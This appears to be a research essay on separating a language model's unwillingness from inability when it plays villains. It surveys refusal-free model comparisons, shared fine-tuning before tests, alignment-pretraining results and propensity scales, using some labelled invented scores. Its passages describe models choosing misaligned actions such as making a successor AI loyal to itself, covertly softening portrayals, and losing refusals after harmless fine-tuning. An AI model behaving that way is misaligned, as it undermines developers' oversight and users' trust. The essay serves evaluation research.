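Suppose a model refuses a plain request to play a poisoner. It agrees when the prompt adds a long story about why the performance is needed, but its portrayal is dull and inconsistent. The model may be holding back, or the extra text may have made it worse at role-play. A poor performance therefore doesn't prove reluctance, even after an open refusal.

Ordinary persona prompts can also make models perform worse. In the study by Ji and colleagues, a professional persona made models worse at following rules. It also raised one Qwen model's score for accurate expert content by 9 points out of 100 but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 5. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that every expert persona tested lowered accuracy on MMLU, though detailed ones improved several kinds of writing, including role-play. Luz de Araujo, Röttger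 and colleagues found in *Principled Personas* (2025) that irrelevant details in a persona lowered performance by almost 30 points in some cases.

The second StrongREJECT experiment suggests a way to measure how much the extra text lowers role-play scores, by adding the same text to the prompt for a harmless character. In an invented example, a model playing a nurse scores 0.80 with a plain prompt and 0.65 with a long story added. It refuses the plain request to play a poisoner but scores 0.55 with the story. The gap between the plain nurse and the poisoner is 0.25, but it falls to 0.10 when both prompts include the story, so the story accounts for the other 0.15. This assumes that the story lowers the model's score equally in both roles.

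*Too Good to be Bad* partly controls for this by giving the models the same expert-actor instructions for every hero and villain. If the instructions made the models worse actors, their portrayals of heroes would also have been worse.

### Comparing a model with its refusal-free version

The first StrongREJECT experiment could be adapted even more directly to role-play. Researchers could give the same villain roles to an ordinary model and to a version of it that doesn't refuse. If the ordinary version played them much worse, its safety training would be a plausible cause. *Too Good to be Bad* makes no such comparison to support its explanation of the gap between how well models play heroes and villains.

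The main objection is that removing refusals can also change a model's ability. In *Abliterated, but Better?*, Zabihi and Pelaseyed (2026) compared ordinary and refusal-reduced versions of two models on the same tasks and found that neither version was consistently better. A difference between two such versions therefore isn't necessarily due to the missing refusals alone.

Harmless roles can help here as well, as these invented scores show.

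| Version of the model | Nurse | Poisoner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Refusal-free | 0.72 | 0.66 |

The refusal-free version scores 0.08 lower than the original as a nurse, so it has probably lost some general skill, but it scores 0.16 higher as a poisoner. The difference-in-differences is therefore 0.24. This might not reflect greater willingness, because the refusal-free version could have learned to write poisoners better if the developers trained it on violent fiction.

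A version made by the model's own developer would be a better control than one made by outsiders, since the developer knows what else changed. Nikolić and colleagues ask companies to give researchers access to such versions. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an article from the research organization FAR.AI, argues that companies should report safety evaluations from before and after adding safeguards. Including a few harmless and villainous roles in those evaluations would provide the missing comparison of role-play with and without safeguards.

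Even a model that never refuses may soften its characters. Souly and colleagues reasoned in the Dolphin experiment that any change in score must be a change in ability, but this holds only if the model is fully willing throughout. They could reasonably assume so for direct questions, where the main alternative to answering was refusing.

The method of *The Jailbreak Tax* could help measure softening. Researchers could take a harmless character that a model plays well, such as a grumpy gardener, and train the model to play him more mildly without saying that it is doing so. They would know how grumpy the gardener was before the training, and that any new mildness came at least partly from it. They could then test whether a judge can tell this model from one that lacks the skill to play grumpy characters well. If the judge can't, its scores for softened villains won't show whether the softening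 comes from a trained habit or a lack of skill.

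## Giving every checkpoint the same fine-tuning before the test

Some checkpoints have had far more training than others in the format of a role-play test. For example, a base model may play a nurse badly in a chat even if it could write one well in a novel. Moskvoretskii and colleagues handled this by rewriting the prompts to suit base models. The alternative is to briefly train every checkpoint on the same examples of the task before testing any of them.

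### Practice at the kind of question

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt developed this control for ordinary benchmarks in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025). They tested 56 base models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. At equal amounts of training computation, models from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on the same multiple-choice questions for MMLU or the same math problems for GSM8K, and the newer models' lead shrank to about half a point on each test.

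To check the method, they deliberately gave some of the older models an unfair advantage by fine-tuning them on the tasks. These models scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K than the older models that weren't fine-tuned. After both groups received the same further training, the difference was 0.6 points on each benchmark.

A question's format can affect scores more than its content. On two other benchmarks, the newer models had no significant lead when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answers' full texts, but they had a large lead when the same answers were listed as options A to D.

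Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the control to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, fine-tuning a separate copy of each model for each benchmark. They used Kendall's tau to measure how well two benchmarks agreed. Tau is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Without ties, this means two benchmarks agreed on average on 76% of model pairs before the fine-tuning and 88% after it.

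Rankings change because an ordinary score depends on both a model's ability and how well its earlier training happened to suit the benchmark. Giving every model the same fine-tuning removes much of the difference in how well they suit it. The fine-tuning doesn't seem to have created the agreement by itself, since the base models that best predicted new text beforehand also tended to rank highest afterwards.

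Zhang and colleagues measure a model's "potential", meaning how well it performs once adapted to a task. This differs slightly from ability as defined here, because a checkpoint can also gain new skill from the added examples.

### Reinforcement learning instead of a training set

The choice of fine-tuning data can greatly affect the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained copies of one small math model on 1,000 examples from each of four data sets. Accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark varied by over 16% depending on the data set.

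Their alternative, published in March 2026, needs only one question with a known answer. Reinforcement learning on that question first teaches the model the form of the task. The model then answers each benchmark question 32 times and earns reward for giving its most common answer. If 20 of the 32 answers to a problem are "12", those 20 earn the reward whether or not 12 is correct. Changing the initial question altered accuracy by less than 1%. In one comparison, the whole procedure took 6.6 times as long as testing the model directly, while fine-tuning took 32 times as long.

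After this training, most of the difference between base models and versions fine-tuned for reasoning disappeared. For one 7-billion-weight Qwen model, the fine-tuned versions' published scores averaged 27 points higher than the base model's, and almost all of that lead disappeared. A Llama base model went from 0.6% to 40.5% on MATH500, while its fine-tuned version went from 50.0% to 46.3%. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning may instead be gains in familiarity with the task. However, models trained on the outputs of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept their lead.

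The second stage is 300 steps of reinforcement learning on math problems, which resembles the training many of the fine-tuned versions had already received. The base model may therefore have caught up by learning the same skills, so a gap that closes under equal training could have been a real difference in ability at the start. This objection to the conclusion also matters for role-play.

The method is also a poor fit for role-play, because a villain's speech has no single correct answer to vote on. If a checkpoint softened a villain in 20 of 32 tries, voting for the most common portrayal would reward the softening. Even in medical diagnosis, where answers are easy to count, a small Qwen model that skipped the first stage learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time.

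### One fine-tuning mixture for every pretrained model

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, used identical fine-tuning to study a persona. They wrote a constitution of 35 articles on matters such as honesty and harm. Another model then added short first-person reflections based on these values to about 10% of the pretraining documents. They wanted the model being trained to learn a persona with these values early, so that post-training could turn that persona into the assistant.

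The researchers trained versions with reflections throughout pretraining, only at the end, at both times or not at all, plus one without harmful documents. They did this at two sizes, 1.7 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens and 3 billion weights trained on 500 billion. They then fine-tuned every version on the same 300,000 example conversations, so the fine-tuning data could not explain differences in the results.

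In one test, the model had to pick which of four actions fit the constitution, without seeing the constitution. Another test presented dilemmas in which an AI could take a risky option, such as deceiving someone. The table compares the models that had reflections throughout pretraining with the ordinary ones.

| Model | Fits constitution, with reflections | Fits constitution, ordinary | Reduction in risky choices |
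|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, before fine-tuning | 52.1% | 49.3% | 2.8 points |
| 3 billion, after | 66.7% | 55.2% | 18.2 points |
| 1.7 billion, after | 37% | 26% | 2.2 points |

The prompts differed before and after fine-tuning, so scores can be compared within a row but not between the first two rows. Even so, giving the larger models the same fine-tuning made them much easier to tell apart. The ordinary small model scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, so its score is weak evidence about its values.

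Minder and colleagues also tested fine-tuning mixtures with 0%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 60% safety examples, keeping the total at 300,000 examples. The models that had reflections from the start did better on both tests at every share, and changing the share made little difference to either test. The success rate of jailbreaks, however, dropped sharply once the mixture included any safety examples, and fell only modestly further beyond 5%. So in these models, resistance to harmful requests depended heavily on the fine-tuning data, while choices in dilemmas depended more on pretraining.

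However, the answers in the fine-tuning mixture expressed the same persona as the reflections and cited the constitution in the same way. The models with reflections had seen this style of writing throughout pretraining, so they were better prepared to learn from the mixture. When the researchers used the original answers to the same prompts instead, these models showed no advantage in the dilemmas. Two base models can therefore look alike or different after the same fine-tuning, depending on what the fine-tuning data contains.

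In a further experiment, the researchers separated the two sources more cleanly by removing every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of the constitution, then checking whether the model would still cite it. Averaged over five articles, the model with reflections did so at 21% of its usual rate, and the ordinary model never did. The remaining citations must have come from pretraining. Researchers comparing role-play could similarly leave out of the fine-tuning data any characters they plan to test.

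### When the same training hides a difference

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, got a different result. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights. For some of the models, they added documents about AI systems that behaved well or badly, which made up about 1% of the data. All the models then went through the same SFT and DPO, using data from OLMo 3. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action in two-option scenarios, such as making a successor AI loyal to themselves rather than to its developers.

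| Pretraining data | Base model | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Most text about AI removed | 30.9% | 30.8% |
| AI behaving badly added | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| AI behaving well added | 9.2% | 13.2% |

The difference between the ordinary model and the one trained on text about well-behaved AI fell from 35.5 points before post-training to 21.7 after it. Some of this fall may come from the prompts, because only those for the base models stated that the model was an AI. When the post-trained models' prompts also stated this, the difference was 28.6 points.

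The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI chose the misaligned action more often than the ordinary model before post-training, but less often afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for post-training to target. The reversal did not occur when they added such documents only in the last tenth or so of base training. That model still chose the misaligned action 44.6% of the time after post-training.

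Post-training removed most of the effect on personality traits. The researchers measured the Big Five and three darker traits (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy) with about 8,000 multiple-choice questions. Among the base models, the one trained on text about well-behaved AI scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy than the ordinary one, while the Big Five scores differed little. After post-training, the remaining differences were inconclusive.

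Some of the differences that disappeared may not have been differences in personality. The base model trained on little text about AI scored closer to chance, probably because it could barely predict how an AI would respond. Half of the options counted as high in the trait, so a model that answered at random would seem to have a fairly dark personality. Training on how an AI responds would correct this error, but it could also erase a real tendency.

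Giving checkpoints the same fine-tuning before a test shows how they behave after that training, which may differ from how they behaved before. For example, documents about badly behaved AI made the post-trained model better behaved but not the base model, so someone who tested only the post-trained models might draw the wrong conclusion about the base model.

The two studies are more consistent than their headline results suggest. In both, how much of the original difference survived probably depended on how closely the fine-tuning matched it. Minder and colleagues found a larger difference after fine-tuning that matched the persona from pretraining, but not after ordinary fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues added documents about AI systems that deceive people or seek power, while their safety data mostly concerned misuse, such as toxic requests. Both studies tested how a model acts as an AI,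 so the effects could be larger or smaller when it plays a character.

### Teaching the form without changing willingness

Tice and colleagues also taught the test format separately, by putting about a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions into the last phase of base training. Their models therefore knew the format before post-training began. The models in the persona study did not learn it from that study's 300,000 conversations. They picked the first letter shown about 95% of the time, and the researchers had to rotate the options to cancel the bias.

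For role-play, the equivalent would be a short set of scenes with harmless characters, such as nurses, gardeners and ship's captains, that teach a base model to take turns and stay in character. The scenes should leave out villains, since practice at playing them could also make a checkpoint more willing to play them. They should also leave out refusals, which would teach the base model to hold back when it did not before.

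Leaving refusals out of the fine-tuning data can make checkpoints that already refuse do so less often. Minder and colleagues trained their finished models further on 60,000 examples from a chemistry education data set. Plain harmful requests then succeeded between 20% and 60% of the time, depending on the model, up from about 2%. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples kept the rate at about 2%. Harmless training can make a checkpoint much more willing, so researchers should measure its refusals before and after training on the added scenes. Adding safety examples to prevent the change would defeat the purpose, because the base model would learn to refuse from them too.

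Researchers should also repeat the comparison with several sets of scenes, preferably by different writers. One reason is the variation that Wang and Heckel found on MATH500. Another is that the scenes might pass on traits they don't show. Blank and colleagues found that a model can pick up sycophancy from preference data with no examples of it, so scenes written by a cautious model might pass on some of its caution even if every character in them is harmless. If the ranking of two checkpoints depends on who wrote the scenes, it isn't a reliable finding about the checkpoints.

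The amount of training also matters. In an invented example, researchers train copies of a base model and a final checkpoint on different numbers of harmless scenes, then have them play a nurse and a poisoner, neither of whom appeared in the training data.

| Training scenes | Base, nurse | Base, poisoner | Final, nurse | Final, poisoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 500 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
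| 50,000 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.72 |

Before fine-tuning, the final checkpoint seems far better at playing the poisoner. After fine-tuning on 500 scenes, the two checkpoints play the nurse almost equally well, but the final checkpoint scores 0.18 lower as the poisoner. This is reasonable evidence that it was holding back, or had lost a skill needed only for playing villains. After 50,000 scenes, the difference in poisoner scores has almost disappeared, perhaps because so much training without refusals has made the final checkpoint more willing. The most useful comparison uses the least fine-tuning that brings the nurse scores close together, and the scores from before fine-tuning should appear beside it.

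## Measuring a tendency on its own scale

Fine-tuning a checkpoint before a test can change how willing it is to play a part. An alternative is to leave the checkpoint unchanged and ask it questions so easy that ability should hardly affect the answers. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, used such questions to measure propensities, which are systematic tendencies such as avoiding risk. They placed each tendency on a scale from −3 to +3, where 0 means no bias.

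### Why a tendency needs a band

Psychologists often analyze ability tests with item response theory, which gives the chance that someone answers a question correctly. A common version is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θ is the person's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The chance of a correct answer always rises with ability, and a sets how sharply. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 0.5. With a = 1, it rises to 0.88 for someone two units more able and falls to 0.12 for someone two units less able. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applies the same formula to language models.

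More of a tendency can hurt. One of the questions offers a red car that gets 19.2 miles per gallon, a blue one that gets 14.9 and a yellow one that gets 21.2. Yellow is the best choice, and a strong preference for either red or blue leads to the wrong car. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each question a band, the range of levels at which a model is likely to choose well. For the cars, it runs from −2 to 2. If l and u are the ends of the band, the chance of success is

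P = A × σ(a′(θ − l)) × σ(a′(u − θ)).

The first σ term is small when the level is too low, and the second is small when the level is too high. If the upper end goes to infinity, the second term becomes 1 and the formula reduces to the one for ability.

The other two symbols are corrections. With r as half the width of the band,

a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1 and A = 1/σ(a′r)².

They make the chance exactly 1 in the middle of the band and roughly 0.5 at its ends, however narrow the band is.

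In one question about risk, a researcher can choose a guaranteed $500, a guaranteed $400, or a gamble that pays $515 with a 75.2% chance and nothing otherwise. The gamble is worth $387 on average, so the guaranteed $500 is best. Positive levels mean avoiding risk. The band runs from −1 to 3, so r = 2. With a = 1, a′ is 1.65 and A is 1.08.

| Level of the tendency | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
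| Chance of success | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.54 |

The last value looks wrong. Someone who hates risk has no reason to turn down a guaranteed $500, so the chance of accepting it should stay close to 1. The band ends at 3 only because the scale ends there. The method therefore probably underestimates extreme tendencies: a model that avoids all risk and gets every such question right fits a level below 3 better than it fits 3.

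### Easy questions and graded prompts

The researchers used AI to generate 1,412 multiple-choice questions about four tendencies: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, extraversion, and giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about (ultracrepidarianism, or "overreach" for short). They made the questions easy because success on ordinary benchmarks depends mostly on ability, which would hide any effect of a tendency.

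Each question has three options. Two appeal to models that lean one way or the other, and a strongly biased model should never choose the third, such as the guaranteed $400. The third option also reduces the success rate of random guessing from a half to a third.

GPT-4.1 set each question's band by comparing the question with a written description of the seven levels, so the bands don't depend on how the tested models did. In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) criticize the more common practice of estimating difficulty from test results. With that practice, a question counts as difficult only because models failed it, and its difficulty changes whenever someone adds a stronger model to the comparison.

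Twelve finished models answered the questions, including GPT-4o, o1 and ten open models with 3 to 70 billion weights. Each answered once without a system prompt and once with each of seven graded prompts. For risk, the +1 prompt gave the model a "mild preference" for certainty. The +2 prompt told it to take the safe option unless the risky one was worth more than twice as much or the safe one meant a significant guaranteed loss. The +3 prompt made the preference for certainty "absolute and unconditional".

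The researchers then estimated each model's level by maximum likelihood, choosing the level that made the observed answers most probable. Suppose a model gets a question with a band from −1 to 3 right and one with a band from −3 to 1 wrong.

| Level | Chance of getting the first right | Chance of getting the second wrong | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
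| 2 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.52 |

The best estimate is about 2. The actual estimates use about 350 questions per tendency instead of two.

### How closely the models followed the prompts

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues define steerability as the correlation between the requested and measured levels of a tendency. The correlation was 0.90 or higher in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and tendency. All twelve models reached 0.90 for color, but only four did for extraversion. Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade had a correlation of 0.12 for extraversion, and the small reasoning model Qwen3-4B-Thinking had 0.30 for extraversion and 0.41 for risk.

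Nemotron and GPT-4o, which had a correlation of 0.60, seem to have followed most of the extraversion prompts, although the researchers describe them as resisting. When told to be extremely introverted, Nemotron measured +2.74, which is strongly extraverted. Without that prompt, its correlation would be about 0.9. GPT-4o's estimate for the same prompt had a standard error of 1.96, so it could have been almost anywhere on the scale. Without it, GPT-4o's correlation would be 0.99. Each of Qwen's low figures also comes largely from one prompt. Dropping the worst of seven points always makes a correlation look better, but these models responded to the other six prompts in roughly the right order.

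The scoring may have caused some of these reversals. It records whether an answer was right, but not which wrong option the model chose. If a model gets nearly every question wrong, its level could be far above the bands or far below them, and the estimate may put it on the wrong side. Nemotron might have been picking the introverted option. Recording which wrong options it chose would settle this.

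### Predicting success on other questions

If the bands describe something real about the questions, they should help predict which ones a model gets right. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues trained one classifier on ratings of how much each question demanded of 18 abilities, and another on those ratings plus the bands. They compared the two by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

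Across six existing benchmarks, the bands raised AUROC by 0.019 on average when the classifier predicted results on a benchmark it had not trained on, so the classifier put about 19 more pairs in every thousand in the right order. Ten of the twelve models in this test showed a gain. When the training data included other questions from the same benchmarks, the gain was only 0.0015, which is indistinguishable from zero.

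Replacing each band with its midpoint lowered AUROC on unseen benchmarks by 0.007 to 0.008. Some loss makes sense, because a midpoint of 0 can describe either a question that only an unbiased model gets right or one where the tendency makes no difference. The drop is modest evidence that the bands are useful. It provides little evidence about whether the levels measured for particular models are accurate, because the classifier's inputs described questions rather than models.

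### Llama 3.2 and overreach

The hardest result to interpret comes from Llama 3.2, the smallest model in the study, with 3 billion weights. The table compares its measured level at each requested level with that of Gemma 3, which has 27 billion weights.

| Model and tendency | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, overreach | −1.72 | −1.54 | −0.86 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 1.22 | 1.67 |
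| Llama 3.2, overreach | −1.64 | −1.56 | −0.81 | −0.61 | −0.58 | −0.21 | −0.18 |
| Llama 3.2, extraversion | −0.24 | −0.75 | −0.38 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

Llama 3.2 stayed on the cautious side even when told to overreach as much as possible. Its steerability is still 0.95, close to Gemma's 0.99, because a correlation measures whether a model moves in the right direction, not how far it moves. Between the two extreme prompts, Gemma's level rose by 3.39 and Llama's by 1.46. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) avoids this problem by measuring miscalibration and unrequested side effects separately.

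Romero-Alvarado and colleagues leave open whether Llama lacked the ability to follow the prompts or was resisting them. Their other results suggest it lacked the ability. Llama also barely responded to requests for extraversion, which it has little reason to resist. At +3 it measured 0.61, while the other eleven models measured between 1.76 and 2.83. Size also seems to matter. When told to overreach as much as possible, the four models with 8 billion weights or fewer averaged 0.44, compared with 1.26 for the six open models with 14 billion or more.

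However, Llama scored 3.30 when told to avoid all risk, so it can follow some graded prompts to the end of the scale. Overreach is also the tendency that post-training is most likely to discourage, since developers want models to admit what they don't know. A lack of ability still seems the better explanation, but some resistance is possible.

The easy questions reduce this ambiguity because nearly any model can find the sensible answer. In one, a journalist asks an economist how a new biomedical technology will affect financial markets. The economist can speculate confidently, admit to knowing little about it, or talk about inflation instead. If a model speculates without being prompted to, the likely reason is a tendency to overreach.

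With a +3 prompt, the model has to understand the instruction, work out which option counts as overreach, and choose it over the sensible answer. A small model might fail at any of these steps, and it will then give the sensible answer and look prudent. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) describes a similar effect in AI agents that operate phones. Taking away the agents' screenshots reduced unsafe actions from 13.0% to 4.1%, but raised the share of cases in which the agents did nothing useful from 35.3% to 77.0%.

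Mistakes can also look like a tendency when there is no prompt. By default, Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 on risk, which is close to extreme risk-seeking. When told to seek risk unconditionally, it scored only −0.27. The instruction is unlikely to have made the model more cautious. A small model may just be bad at comparing gambles, in which case the scoring has counted its errors as risk-seeking.

Voudouris and colleagues suggest a way to separate the two explanations. They define a capability as something that varies with a task's demands, and a propensity as something that varies with incentives. Researchers could therefore keep Llama's incentives to overreach the same and make the instruction easier to follow, perhaps by adding two worked examples. If Llama then overreached, ability was probably the limit. They could also keep the instruction the same and change the incentives, perhaps by explaining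 that the answers are for a comedy about a pompous expert. A large effect would point to resistance. Asking Llama to identify the overreaching option would show whether it can at least recognize overreaching.

### Twenty-eight more scales

In October 2026, several of the same researchers published scales for 28 tendencies in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026). Some of these tendencies are much closer to villainy, such as psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people), and the battery also covers altruism. GPT-4o wrote its 8,376 questions from descriptions of the levels.

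Each question is meant to separate two neighboring levels. For example, a model at +2 should choose the biased option and a model at +1 should choose the right one, so the intended band runs from −3 to +1. Every band extends to one end of the scale, so a question can detect either too much of a tendency or too little, but not both.

GPT-5.1 then rated every question without seeing the intended band. Its band matched the intended one exactly 30.5% of the time, and was within one level of it at both ends 83.2% of the time. Psychopathy had the lowest rate of exact matches, at 6.2%, though 77.6% of its ratings were within one level.

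The 83.2% agreement is good evidence that the questions test the intended direction of bias, but weak evidence that they separate neighboring levels. Each direction has only three bands, so a rater that recognized the direction but always chose the middle band would match exactly a third of the time and be within one level every time.

Romero and colleagues have not yet used the battery to measure any model. It also can't measure villain role-play as it stands, because its right answers always serve a stated goal that the bias would harm, while the right answer in role-play depends on the character.

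### Building a deceit scale for checkpoints

The battery's rubrics could still serve as a template. On a scale for deceit, a character at −3 would tell the truth even if it ruined them, and one at +3 would lie even if the lie ruined them. A character at 0 would lie only when it served their purpose, as a competent schemer does.

Suppose a border guard asks a spy for her name. The right answer is the false name in her papers, and the band is −1 to 3. Later, her handler asks where she hid the stolen plans. Now the right answer is the truth, and the band is −3 to 1. A checkpoint that gets both right measures about 0. If it lies to both, it measures about 2, as in the earlier calculation, and if it tells both the truth, it measures about −2. A softened schemer would therefore have a negative level.

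The spy can serve as a benign baseline for a villain who needs the same skill, such as a con artist who robs pensioners. The con artist's questions would need the same bands, and researchers would then give every checkpoint the same graded prompts for both characters. These invented results show the measured levels when the requested level is +2.

| Checkpoint | Spy | Con artist |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 1.7 | 1.6 |
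| After DPO | 1.8 | 0.4 |

The DPO checkpoint can evidently follow the prompt and pick out a lie, because it does both as the spy. Its low level as the con artist would be reasonable evidence that it had become less willing to play him. Steerability could hide this change, as it did for Llama, so researchers should publish the measured levels too.

Refusals need their own category. If they were scored as errors, a checkpoint that refused every question about the con artist would get both kinds of question wrong, and its estimate could land at either end of the scale. The third option also helps here, because a checkpoint that often has the spy talk about the weather is probably failing to follow the scene, so its level is weak evidence about deceit.

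Comparing a base model with later checkpoints is harder, even if the base model gets suitable prompts and passes a reliability test. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving human tests to AI, explains a further condition called measurement invariance, which requires that test-takers from two groups who have the same level of a trait be equally likely to give each answer. If two checkpoints respond alike to most of the spy's questions but very differently to one, that question may be measuring something else in one of them. Researchers should check for this using the harmless character, because differences on the con artist's questions may be the effect they are looking for.

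The checkpoints also need the same system prompts and safety filters. Voudouris and colleagues compare a filtered model to a fragile glass in a protective box. The glass is just as fragile inside the box, but testing the two together will give a different result.

Graded prompts specify how deceitful a model should be, so they partly measure how well it follows instructions. Researchers can instead vary the situation and keep the instruction the same. *Propensity Inference* (2026) describes tests that varied 12 features of a model's environment while LLM judges looked for specific unsanctioned acts. In a role-play version, the con artist might stand to gain $10 from a lie in one scene and $10,000 in another. A checkpoint that understood the character should have him lie more often for the larger sum. If it had the spy lie more often as the stakes rose, but had the con artist tell the truth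 whatever the amount, the reason is probably not that it misunderstood the situation.

Choosing a lie is easier than writing a convincing one, so researchers could also have each checkpoint write the same scenes in full and ask people to score them on the same seven levels. If the DPO checkpoint chose the con artist's lies but wrote him as honest, the multiple-choice scale would not have detected the softening.
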